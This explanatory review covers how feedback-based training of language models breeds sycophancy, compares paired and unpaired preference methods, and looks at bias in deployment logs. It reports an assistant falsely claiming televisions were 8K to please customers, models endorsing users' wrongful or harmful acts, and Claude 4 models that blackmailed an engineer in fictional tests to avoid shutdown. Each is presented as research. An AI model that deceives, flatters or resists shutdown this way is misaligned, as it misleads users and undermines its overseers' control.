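Even a careful user can approve of a false answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated an online shop's assistant that had access to product specifications the customer couldn't see. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, buying nothing scored 0, and a purchase that lacked a feature the customer needed scored −1. As they trained the assistant on feedback given right after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while this score fell below zero. In one example, the assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the shop's televisions were 8K, when neither was.

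The feedback in this experiment consisted of preference pairs. A Llama model in the customer's role compared two conversations and chose the better one, so the failure came from when it had to judge. Liang and colleagues express the value that a user assigns to a conversation straight afterwards as

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, $b$ is what the user then believes about the state of the world $s$, and $U$ is the benefit of what the user does next. The assistant can raise this value by being useful or by making the user's beliefs more optimistic.

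The paper's remedy is to replace $b$ with a prediction that doesn't depend on what the assistant said. A language model simulates the purchase and its result, and the judge gives feedback only after seeing them. An assistant trained this way said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution, and the true score rose along with satisfaction. A shop could do something similar by waiting for returns and refund requests before it collects feedback. Waiting is less practical for a question about inheritance tax, because someone who got a wrong answer might not find out for years.

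Real ratings show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort the user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude. Each kind received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation, as did conversations in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average, however, when users appeared to have acted against their own values and noticed the harm, for example by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it.

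Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. Users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer.

### Flattery and its effect on other people

An answer can also harm someone who never sees it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11,587 queries asking for advice about the user's own conduct to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

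The queries came in three sets. The first contained ordinary requests for advice, where people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models endorsed it 48% more. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The figure for people was 0% because the researchers had picked only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The third set described harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

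The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dilemma taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical model. The table gives the effect of flattery in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

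| | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the flattering answers more, and often described them as "objective" or "fair". These answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered. The effect on their judgement was no weaker when the answer had a machine-like tone or when they knew an AI had written it.

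A company that trained on ratings or return visits would therefore have favoured the flattering version. OpenAI has blamed a sycophantic episode in 2025 on giving short-term signals too much weight. The preference was modest, though, at half a point to one point for quality. Cheng and colleagues also compared endorsement only with disapproval, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated, and the evidence that flattery misled each of them is weaker than the evidence that users like it.

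### Preferences as the object of alignment

The objections in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) to treating users' preferences as the target would apply even if users were well informed and cared about everyone affected. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, often while they are choosing, and revise them as they learn. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so a person who has long had few options may ask for very little. When someone's preferences change or conflict, a developer needs something besides the preferences themselves to decide which to serve.

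The problem is worse for an assistant that can influence what its users want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that measured satisfaction rises both when a system respects people's wishes and when it changes those wishes to ones that are easier to satisfy. For example, a user could be fully satisfied with an assistant because they had learned to expect only short, agreeable answers.

Tan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with the standards of its role instead. For a general assistant, this means the ideal of a good assistant, which respects the values behind a request. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It may refuse requests that would harm others. A judge should then ask whether a good assistant would have given this answer, and a user can say yes while disliking the answer.

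Critics of user approval as a target argue that paid annotators already judge answers against a standard. Developers ask them whether an answer is helpful, truthful and harmless, so their comparisons only loosely reflect their own preferences. If that is right, a company that replaces annotators with thumbs-up clicks changes what is being judged as well as who judges it, because most users click according to whether the answer pleased them.

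Tan and colleagues accept preference-based training for limited tasks such as planning a trip or solving homework problems, where people know how to weigh one consideration against another. Shortening an email probably qualifies too. Their objection matters more for an assistant that advises the same person about work, family and money over several years.

### Examples and principles from developers

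Developers who distrust approval can write principles for how the model should behave and produce examples that follow them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used such material to correct a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the models worked as autonomous agents with access to a company's email, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

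The researchers began with training examples close to the tests, generating scenarios in which the model had a goal and an unethical way of achieving it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these only lowered its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%. Choosing the transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, a reward model used in its ordinary training, worked even worse. The researchers then prompted the model to think about ethics when it wrote the examples, so that its answers gave reasons for behaving well. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as many lowered it to about 1%.

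Next they tried conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. This dataset improved the test results as much as the largest set of examples similar to the test, with about 1/28 of the text. The quality of the answers was crucial, since the rate of misbehaviour was 19% without the rewriting step.

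In other experiments, the researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, before teaching it to hold conversations. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to address blackmail. The improvement from training on documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on examples close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits, where the model trained on ethical advice did best. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such examples, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

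Kutasov and colleagues think a model needs to learn why an action is right. A transcript in which an agent passes up a chance to blackmail someone shows what to do in that scenario, and a model can copy it without learning a general principle. In situations that safety training doesn't cover, they believe, the model falls back on what it absorbed in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. Explanations can carry over to new situations, while documents and stories change the expectations the model falls back on. They admit that they don't fully understand why these methods work. Training on examples similar to a test also means the test is no longer a useful warning.

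The model learned to predict the text in these datasets, none of which consisted of preference pairs or unpaired labels. The results are good evidence that a small amount of carefully written material can correct a failure that users' ratings of ordinary chats would probably never have revealed. However, Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare this training with training on user feedback, and they regard it as an addition to reinforcement learning with good rewards.

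### Flattery in annotators' comparisons

Advocates of user feedback can reply that annotators reward flattery too. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and attributes this to the comparison itself. It argues that asking which answer is better reduces a complicated judgement to one choice, which leaves agreement with the user as an easy cue for quality. On this view, more comparisons wouldn't help, so developers should rely on rules about what a model must not do.

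Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, locate the cause more precisely. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $y_1$ be an answer that agrees with it and $y_0$ one that corrects it. They define the judges' bias as

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{P(y_0\succ y_1\mid x)}\right]$$

where the average runs over answers that the model might give before this training. If the judgements fit the Bradley-Terry model, an ideal reward model favours agreement on average exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. Suppose judges choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. Then $B(x)$ is about −0.09, and the reward model favours correction, because one emphatic verdict outweighs nine mild ones. Comparisons don't have to teach sycophancy if judges punish the worst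 flattery hard enough.

A small bias toward agreement can still have a large effect. If every agreeing answer scores $\Delta$ more than every correction, training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Judges who choose the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time produce a $\Delta$ of 0.1. With $\beta=0.1$, a model that agreed with a false belief 20% of the time before training would agree 40% of the time afterward.

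Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models on questions to which they had added a user's mistaken opinion. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Preference datasets therefore share the fault that critics find in user approval. Checking whether annotators agree with one another may not expose this fault, because annotators who work under the same conditions can share a bias, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes.

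Users may still be worse judges than independent annotators, because a person who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that confirms it, and an annotator may not share the belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, but they didn't test this. Sharma and colleagues offer indirect support. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead Claude to take over the user's judgement, and chose among 32 answers to each with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing answers this way didn't much change how often they took over the user's judgement, whereas users had been more likely to give a thumbs-up to conversations in which this happened.

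### What developers overlook

Curated training data has gaps wherever its creators didn't think to look. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the data on avoiding harm came from chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues now consider this gap largely responsible for the blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to the old chats and varying the instructions reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. The repair was easy once the researchers had found the gap. A list of approved and forbidden answers doesn't show what is missing from it, but records of what people do with a product can.

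Developers can also build in a bias without noticing. Olmo 3's preference data made the model more sycophantic even though no users were involved. Developers' principles may also suit them better than the people affected. Tan and colleagues want everyone affected by an AI system to help negotiate its standards, and they warn of a "tyranny of creator values" if one powerful system planned for all of humanity. Sharma and colleagues, who also criticize short-term approval, add that an assistant disempowers users when it replaces their values with its own, however good its intentions. Although a written principle can stop a model from telling a user that a quarrel was entirely a friend's fault, it can't determine how much the friendship is worth to the user.

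## Do unpaired labels train as good a model as pairs?

Researchers usually test this by training one model on a preference dataset and another on the same answers with the pairing removed, then asking a judge which model answers better. The two models mostly perform about equally well. Each format clearly wins in some comparisons, but those wins seem to depend more on the loss function, the learning rate and the judge's instructions than on whether the labels are paired. Nearly all the unpaired labels also came from splitting pairs, which makes them easier to learn from than thumbs-up ratings in a product log.

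### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three models from the first Llama family (7, 13 and 30 billion) on a mixture of three public preference datasets. For each test prompt, GPT-4 compared the model's answer with one that would have served as a supervised finetuning example, often written by a person.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, normally needs a reward model. A cruder offline version, tested before KTO, instead gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1. It did as well as DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, where it did much worse, and it was unstable and sensitive to its settings. KTO was competitive with DPO at every size when both were applied after supervised finetuning.

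The ties among the smaller models are weak evidence that unpaired labels work as well as pairs. In four of the seven models, those with up to 7 billion parameters, the methods in the first round of tests added almost nothing to supervised finetuning. Methods with so little effect will tie whatever data they learn from.

The differences were larger when the researchers skipped supervised finetuning. KTO then beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The DPO models wrote much longer answers and sometimes invented an entire conversation, including the user's next questions. One possible reason is that DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely and the probability moves to text that nobody has judged. The two larger Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with finetuning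 followed by KTO. That would help a company with plenty of labels but few good examples to imitate, though most developers finetune first.

### Where the gain in mathematics came from

KTO's most striking win came on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised finetuning. Ethayarajh and colleagues gave it one pass through UltraFeedback with each method. GSM8K tests school mathematics, BBH harder reasoning, and TyDiQA question answering in several languages. The average also covers two other benchmarks:

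| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 | 39.7 |
| KTO with DPO's curve | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 | 36.4 |

Replacing DPO with KTO added 13.5 points on GSM8K. Most of that gain remained when KTO used only one answer from each pair, which halved the data.

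The last row suggests that Zephyr benefited from the shape of KTO's curve rather than from unpaired labels. For that run, the researchers kept the labels and the reference point but replaced KTO's logistic curve $\sigma$ with $\log\sigma$, the function DPO uses. Almost all of the advantage disappeared, leaving an average only 0.3 points above DPO's. KTO's curve is nearly flat where an answer's implied reward is already extreme, so such answers have little effect on training. A full test would also train a model on pairs with KTO's curve, to see whether pairs gain as much from it.

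Changing KTO's settings affected its GSM8K score nearly as much as switching to DPO did. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 lowered the score from 54.0 to 45.0, and doubling the weight on desirable answers lowered it to 43.0. All three scores are above DPO's 40.0.

### Single labels and pairs with the same curve

The experiments by Jung and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the data format, because BCO applies $\log\sigma$ to single answers just as DPO applies it to pairs. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on Capybara, a dataset of conversations. They used the same learning rate and $\beta$ for every method and repeated each run with three random seeds. They then used GPT-4o to compare the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the test set.

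BCO and DPO performed about equally well, and where BCO did better on UltraFeedback, the difference was not significant. KTO improved on supervised finetuning but did worse than DPO in most cases, as did BCO without its shift $\delta$. Single labels therefore matched pairs only when the method also had a good reference point.

On HelpSteer2's scored answers, Jung and colleagues also tested IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs like DPO but with a squared function in place of the logistic one. The AlpacaEval scores in this table are adjusted for the length of the answers, and the Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about two points:

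| Training | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO (pairs) | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| IPO (pairs) | 30.3 | 20.4 | 33.0 | 50.2 |
| KTO (labels) | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO (labels) | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

For Llama, IPO scored four points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval and nine points lower on Arena-Hard, although both learned from the same pairs. BCO, which learns from unpaired labels, never differed from DPO by as much as three points. For a developer choosing among these methods, the loss function would therefore matter more than the format of the data.

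The comparison also depends on the base model. DPO hardly changed Qwen's scores, probably because Qwen's developers had already trained it thoroughly. A tie between two formats on such a model, like the ties on the small Pythia models, is weak evidence that the formats work equally well.

### Learning rates and judges

KTO beat DPO in its inventors' tests but mostly lost in those by Jung and colleagues. One possible explanation is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's rate, because its implied rewards tend to be smaller, and they recommend starting at $5\times10^{-6}$ for a model with 8 billion parameters. Jung and colleagues trained every method at $5\times10^{-7}$ or less. Their KTO models stayed close to the reference model. They attribute this to KTO's reference point, but a low learning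 rate would have the same effect.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Ethayarajh and colleagues also used DPO's learning rate for KTO in most of their own comparisons, and KTO still performed competitively. They also considered the drop in the reference point normal. They expected the estimate to approach zero whenever supervised finetuning had already used the same desirable answers, as in Jung and colleagues' runs on UltraFeedback and Capybara, and they advised developers to set it to zero in such cases to save computation.

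The judges also had different instructions. Ethayarajh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4o to consider depth and level of detail, among other qualities, but to ignore length itself. In Jung and colleagues' tests, KTO's answers were shorter than DPO's. On Capybara, for example, the smaller Llama model averaged 323 tokens with KTO, 387 with DPO and 417 with BCO. Jung and colleagues note that a model's performance rose roughly with the length of its answers. The difference in instructions may therefore explain why KTO won when the judge was asked to consider conciseness but lost when it was asked to consider detail.

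Little of this evidence comes from human judges. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, once with KTO and once with DPO, and had annotators compare each model's answers with the dataset's own. The KTO model won 72.9% of 214 comparisons and the DPO model won 62.1%, a significant difference. When GPT-4 judged the same two models on a larger set, their win rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on only about two thirds of individual answers.

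### Search agents, images and diffusion language models

A search agent answers a question through a long series of searches and page visits, and whole runs are awkward to pair. *Bathys* (2026) describes an agent trained with both formats on the same pool of data, which included the agent's own earlier runs, runs by a stronger model, and examples of failed searches. For KTO, the developers labelled each run as desirable or undesirable. For DPO, they paired complete, well-supported runs with typical failures. KTO gave the stronger and more stable model, so they built the next stage of training on it. They caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because the two recipes also differ in how the data was prepared, and the choice of which runs to pair affects what DPO can learn.

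In image generation, a paired method scored higher than an unpaired one. *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that its method beat Diffusion-KTO, a version of KTO for image models, on all five benchmarks. The margins were small, for example 0.510 to 0.501 on GenEval and 58.2 to 55.5 on ImageReward. The paired method also uses different captions for the preferred and rejected images, so its advantage may not come from the pairs.

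Some language models also use diffusion. They start with an answer in which every token is masked and fill in the tokens over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. DPO and KTO both use the probability that a model gives a particular answer, but nobody can calculate it exactly for these models. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, estimate it by masking random tokens and measuring how well the model restores them. Training on a single label requires this estimate for one answer instead of the two in a pair, so it takes about half the memory per example.

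Jindal and colleagues applied their version of KTO to LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the trained model beat the original in 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3% on UltraFeedback, counting ties as half a win. With GPT-4.1 mini as judge, the figures were 63.8% and 62.2%. LLaDA 1.5, which other researchers trained on about 350,000 pairs, scored 57.2% and 60.3% against the same original. Jindal and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't like for like, because their model was trained on data from the same two datasets as the test prompts and LLaDA 1.5 was trained on a different mixture.

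Their experiments support two earlier findings more firmly. The first is that the reference point matters, since subtracting the average implied reward of each batch raised the win rate by 5 to 9 points, depending on the settings. The second is that good examples help more than bad ones. Removing desirable answers hurt the model much more than removing undesirable ones, even after reweighting. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from complaints, which far outnumber compliments in chat logs.

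### Labels made by splitting pairs

Most of these labels came from splitting preference pairs, so each prompt has one good answer and one bad one, however hard the prompt is. This avoids the problem that defenders of comparisons worry about most, which is that labels may partly reflect the difficulty of the prompt.

Suppose users approve of 90% of answers to an easy prompt, A, and 20% of answers to a hard prompt, B. If 1,000 users rate one answer each to A and another 1,000 rate one each to B, the log contains 900 good and 100 bad labels for A, and 200 good and 800 bad for B. Splitting 1,000 preference pairs per prompt into single labels instead gives 1,000 good and 1,000 bad labels for each prompt. A method that uses the same baseline for every prompt would misjudge answers in the log, but not in the split pairs, where half the labels are good for both prompts. Splitting pairs also removes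 differences between strict and lenient raters if the same person judged both answers in each pair.

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran two tests of whether KTO was benefiting from training data that came in pairs. In the first, they randomly discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers before training Llama 7B, so most undesirable answers were no longer paired with a desirable one. They raised the weight on the remaining desirable answers to 13.33 to compensate, and the model still outperformed DPO trained on the full data. In the second, they kept only one answer per prompt from OpenAssistant, which cut the data for Mistral 7B by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the dataset's own 63.1% of the time. The figure was 65.2% for KTO with all the answers, 60.0% for DPO and 62.1% for Mistral's official assistant, with margins of error between three and four points.

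These tests show that training a model doesn't require both answers to a prompt. They leave open whether a judge needs to see both, because somebody had already compared the two answers before the researchers discarded one. The researchers also discarded answers at random, so a hard prompt was as likely to keep a good label as an easy one. In a log of user feedback, hard prompts would have fewer good labels to begin with.

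Labels made by splitting pairs can also be worse than real ones. Jindal and colleagues had their judge compare the datasets' answers with those of the untrained LLaDA model. On one dataset, the rejected answers won 47.3% of the time, so answers labelled "undesirable" were about as good as the model's own. A user who saw only one of them might well have clicked thumbs-up. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their conversion of pairs into labels naive and expect a more careful one to work better. The results on split pairs could therefore overstate or understate how well unpaired labels work, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

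### Labels given to single answers

A few comparisons used labels that didn't depend on which answer was better. Programming is the simplest case, because a program can test each solution and record whether it passes. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models on one pool of solutions, using pass or fail labels for KTO and pairs of one passing and one failing solution for DPO. KTO was higher on five of the seven scores and DPO on the other two, and the largest gap was 0.012. Hard problems get more failures, so this is some evidence that KTO works when prompts differ in difficulty. However, a pass mark from a program is far more reliable than a click, and KTO could also use solutions that had no suitable partner.

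BCO may have beaten DPO on HelpSteer2 because some pairs contained two answers labeled bad. Jung and colleagues converted scores into labels, counting only a 4 as a thumbs-up. They dropped pairs with equal scores, so at most one answer in each of the remaining 7,221 pairs could have a 4. About 39% of the 14,442 answers had one, which means that both answers counted as bad in nearly a quarter of the pairs. BCO learned to avoid both, whereas DPO learned to prefer the less bad one. KTO received the same labels as BCO but beat DPO only on the smaller models.

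Richemond and colleagues compared KTO with Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which learns a separate baseline for each prompt. They trained T5 models from Google on UltraFeedback's scores, and PaLM 2 judged the answers:

| | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

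DRO's lead shrank considerably on the larger model. DRO also had better data, because it learned from the scores themselves, while KTO used only whether a score was above or below its batch's average. On the smaller model, the researchers tried three values of $\beta$ for KTO, and its win rate against the starting model ranged from 61.9% to 67.5%. The highest value did best, so a higher one might have done even better. They didn't test DPO, so we don't know whether either method would have matched training on pairs made from the same scores.

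In all these comparisons, the labels came from annotators, AI judges or programs, never from people using the model being trained. The experiments vary the format of the feedback but provide almost no evidence about the effect of its source.

### A decisive test

A decisive experiment would vary format and source separately. Suppose a company randomly shows some users one answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and shows others two answers and asks which is better. Annotators then judge the same answers in both formats, with some of them seeing only one answer to each prompt. This produces four datasets:

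| | One answer, good or bad | Two answers, which is better |
|---|---|---|
| Users | clicks on single answers | users' choices |
| Annotators | marks on single answers | annotators' choices |

The company would train a model on each dataset from the same starting point, without rebalancing the labels. BCO and DPO would be sensible methods to compare because both use the logistic loss, but each needs its own search for the best learning rate and $\beta$. The company should also run the comparison twice, once with equal numbers of judgements and once with equal spending, since the main argument for unpaired labels is that they are cheaper.

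New users would then try the four models without knowing which was which. Some would rate single answers and others would choose between two, in case one kind of test favours models trained in the same format. Experts would check a sample for errors and flattery that users miss. Ethayarajh and colleagues also call for tests on models in real use.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Telling a win rate of 52% from an even split, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about

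$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.25}{0.02^2}=4{,}900$$

comparisons between two models. The human evaluation of KTO had 214 for each method, enough to detect only large differences.

If single labels trained as good a model as pairs when annotators gave them but not when users did, the format would be sound and the problem would be how or when users click. If single labels trained a worse model in both cases, developers would have reason to keep collecting comparisons, whether from annotators or users.

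## How much usable information do deployment logs hold?

A busy product can log millions of answers, but users rate very few of them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers that has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Developers clicked one on about 200 turns, 0.6% of the total. Their next prompts expressed sentiment more often, with about 7% negative and 1% positive. At those rates, a million turns would yield 6,000 clicks and 80,000 messages with some sign of approval or annoyance. *WildFeedback* (2024) found such signs in 12.8% of the longer conversations in WildChat, where dissatisfaction was about 2.5 times as common as satisfaction.

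Thousands of labels are enough to train on. But the people who click are not a random sample of users, and they can only click on answers that the old model gave.

### Who clicks

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are good. If 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 3% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the log contains 7 thumbs-up and 9 thumbs-down. Thumbs-up make up only 44% of the ratings, even though 70% of the answers were good.

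A company that knew both click rates could correct this easily. Each thumbs-up stands for 100 satisfied users, and each thumbs-down for about 33 dissatisfied ones. With $U$ thumbs-up, $D$ thumbs-down, and click rates $r_+$ and $r_-$ for satisfied and dissatisfied users, the share of good answers is

$$q=\frac{U/r_+}{U/r_+ + D/r_-}=\frac{7/0.01}{7/0.01+9/0.03}=\frac{700}{700+300}=0.7$$

The estimate depends only on the ratio of the two click rates. If dissatisfied users were 1.5 times as likely to click as satisfied ones, the same 16 clicks would imply that 54% of the answers were good. If they were six times as likely, the figure would be 82%.

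Companies seldom know the ratio, because they would have to know how many satisfied users clicked nothing. Sharma and colleagues warn that ratings of Claude probably over-represent both very good and very bad conversations. Surveys help only a little. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), 400 of 526 users of language models said they had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point, and 152 had written a comment. Of 78 people who gave reasons for not leaving feedback, 27 hadn't known they could. These figures don't measure how likely a satisfied user is to rate a particular answer.

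The ratio probably varies between kinds of answer, and this can make worse answers look better than good ones. If it were the same for every kind, all answers would look worse than they are, but the better ones would still look better, so the harm to training would be limited. For example, an assistant might answer programming questions with either a complete program, which is good 70% of the time, or a rough outline, which is good 50% of the time. Satisfied users click thumbs-up 1% of the time in both cases. Dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 6% of the time when a program crashes, but only 1% of the time when an outline is vague. Per 1,000 answers, the programs get 7 thumbs-up and 18 thumbs-down, while the outlines get 5 of each, so a model trained on these labels would switch to outlines.

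Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to replace the missing click rates with rough assumptions. Their method groups requests by topic, estimates the quality of answers to each topic, and then weights the topics by their share of all traffic instead of their share of clicks. For one topic with $N$ answers, the expected counts are

$$\mathbb{E}[U]=N\,q\,r_+,\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=N\,(1-q)\,r_-$$

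These are two equations with three unknowns. The log in the example fits 70% quality with click rates of 1% and 3%, but it fits 35% quality with click rates of 2% and 1.4% equally well. More clicks wouldn't help to choose between them.

The method therefore starts from a range of plausible click rates, which the data can shift. The default range for satisfied users centres on 7%, and the method assumes dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click. It assumes almost nothing about quality itself.

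Morandi and Viswanathan used UltraFeedback to test how well the share of good answers can be estimated from clicks. They counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10, which made 62.5% of the answers good. They then simulated users who clicked on some of the answers. Raw clicks gave an estimate of 26%, and correcting for how often users clicked in each topic raised it to 38%. The full method gave 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. That interval is wide, but such intervals contained the true share in all 50 repetitions of the simulation. Similar models without the method's assumptions about clicks were off by 22 to 33 percentage points.

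The test favored the method's assumptions, because the simulated satisfied users clicked between 2% and 12% of the time, which averages to exactly the assumed 7%. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click, the method was off by 12.5 points, while the raw clicks were off by only 2.5. The method also dropped nearly half of the answers because their prompts didn't fit any topic.

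For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the assumptions from the product's own counts, provisionally guessing that half of its answers are good. In the example, that gives a click rate of 1.4% for satisfied users and a ratio of 1.3. With those numbers, the formula gives a quality of 50%, the same as the guess. They deny that this is circular, because the ranges are wide enough to allow for a wrong guess. Wide ranges make the estimate suitably uncertain, but they don't move it towards 70%. The method looks more useful for tracking changes, since a company can keep the same assumptions across models as long as the buttons stay the same. To find the actual level, the company would need annotators to judge a random sample of answers, which Morandi and Viswanathan also recommend as a check.

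### Answers the old model never gave

Even if every user rated every answer, the log would cover only the old model's answers. Suppose the old model answered a common request briefly 80% of the time and at length 20%, and users approved of 60% of the brief answers and 90% of the long ones. A company wants to know how often users would approve of answers from a new model that answers at length 80% of the time.

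The standard solution is inverse-propensity weighting, which counts each logged answer according to how much more often the new model would give it:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the old model, $\pi$ is the new one, and $r_i$ is 1 if the user approved and 0 otherwise. Long answers get a weight of $0.8/0.2=4$ and brief ones $0.2/0.8=0.25$. A log of 1,000 answers would contain 180 approved long ones and 480 approved brief ones, so the estimate is $(180\times4+480\times0.25)/1000=0.84$, which equals the approval rate the new model would get.

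Now suppose the old model answered at length only once in 1,000 times. Each long answer would then have a weight of 800. More than a third of logs with 1,000 entries would contain no long answers, and the estimate from those logs would be about 0.12. One approved long answer would raise it to 0.92, and two would raise it to 1.72, which is impossible for an approval rate. The estimate is right on average over many logs, but a company has only one log. If the old model never answered at length, weighting can't correct the estimate because there are no long answers to weight.

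*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), which set out how to learn from such logs, reduces this problem by capping the weights. But the cap also introduces error. With a maximum weight of 50, the average estimate in the last example would be about 0.17, when the true value is 0.84. The paper therefore also penalises uncertainty, so that training favours new models whose performance can be estimated reliably from the log. In practice, these models behave much like the old one, so the penalty has a similar effect to the KL penalty in preference training.

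Language models make the problem much worse because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a 200-token answer, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, if the new model makes each token 5% more likely, and about 0.00004 if it makes each token 5% less likely. With weights this uneven, a few answers determine most of the estimate.

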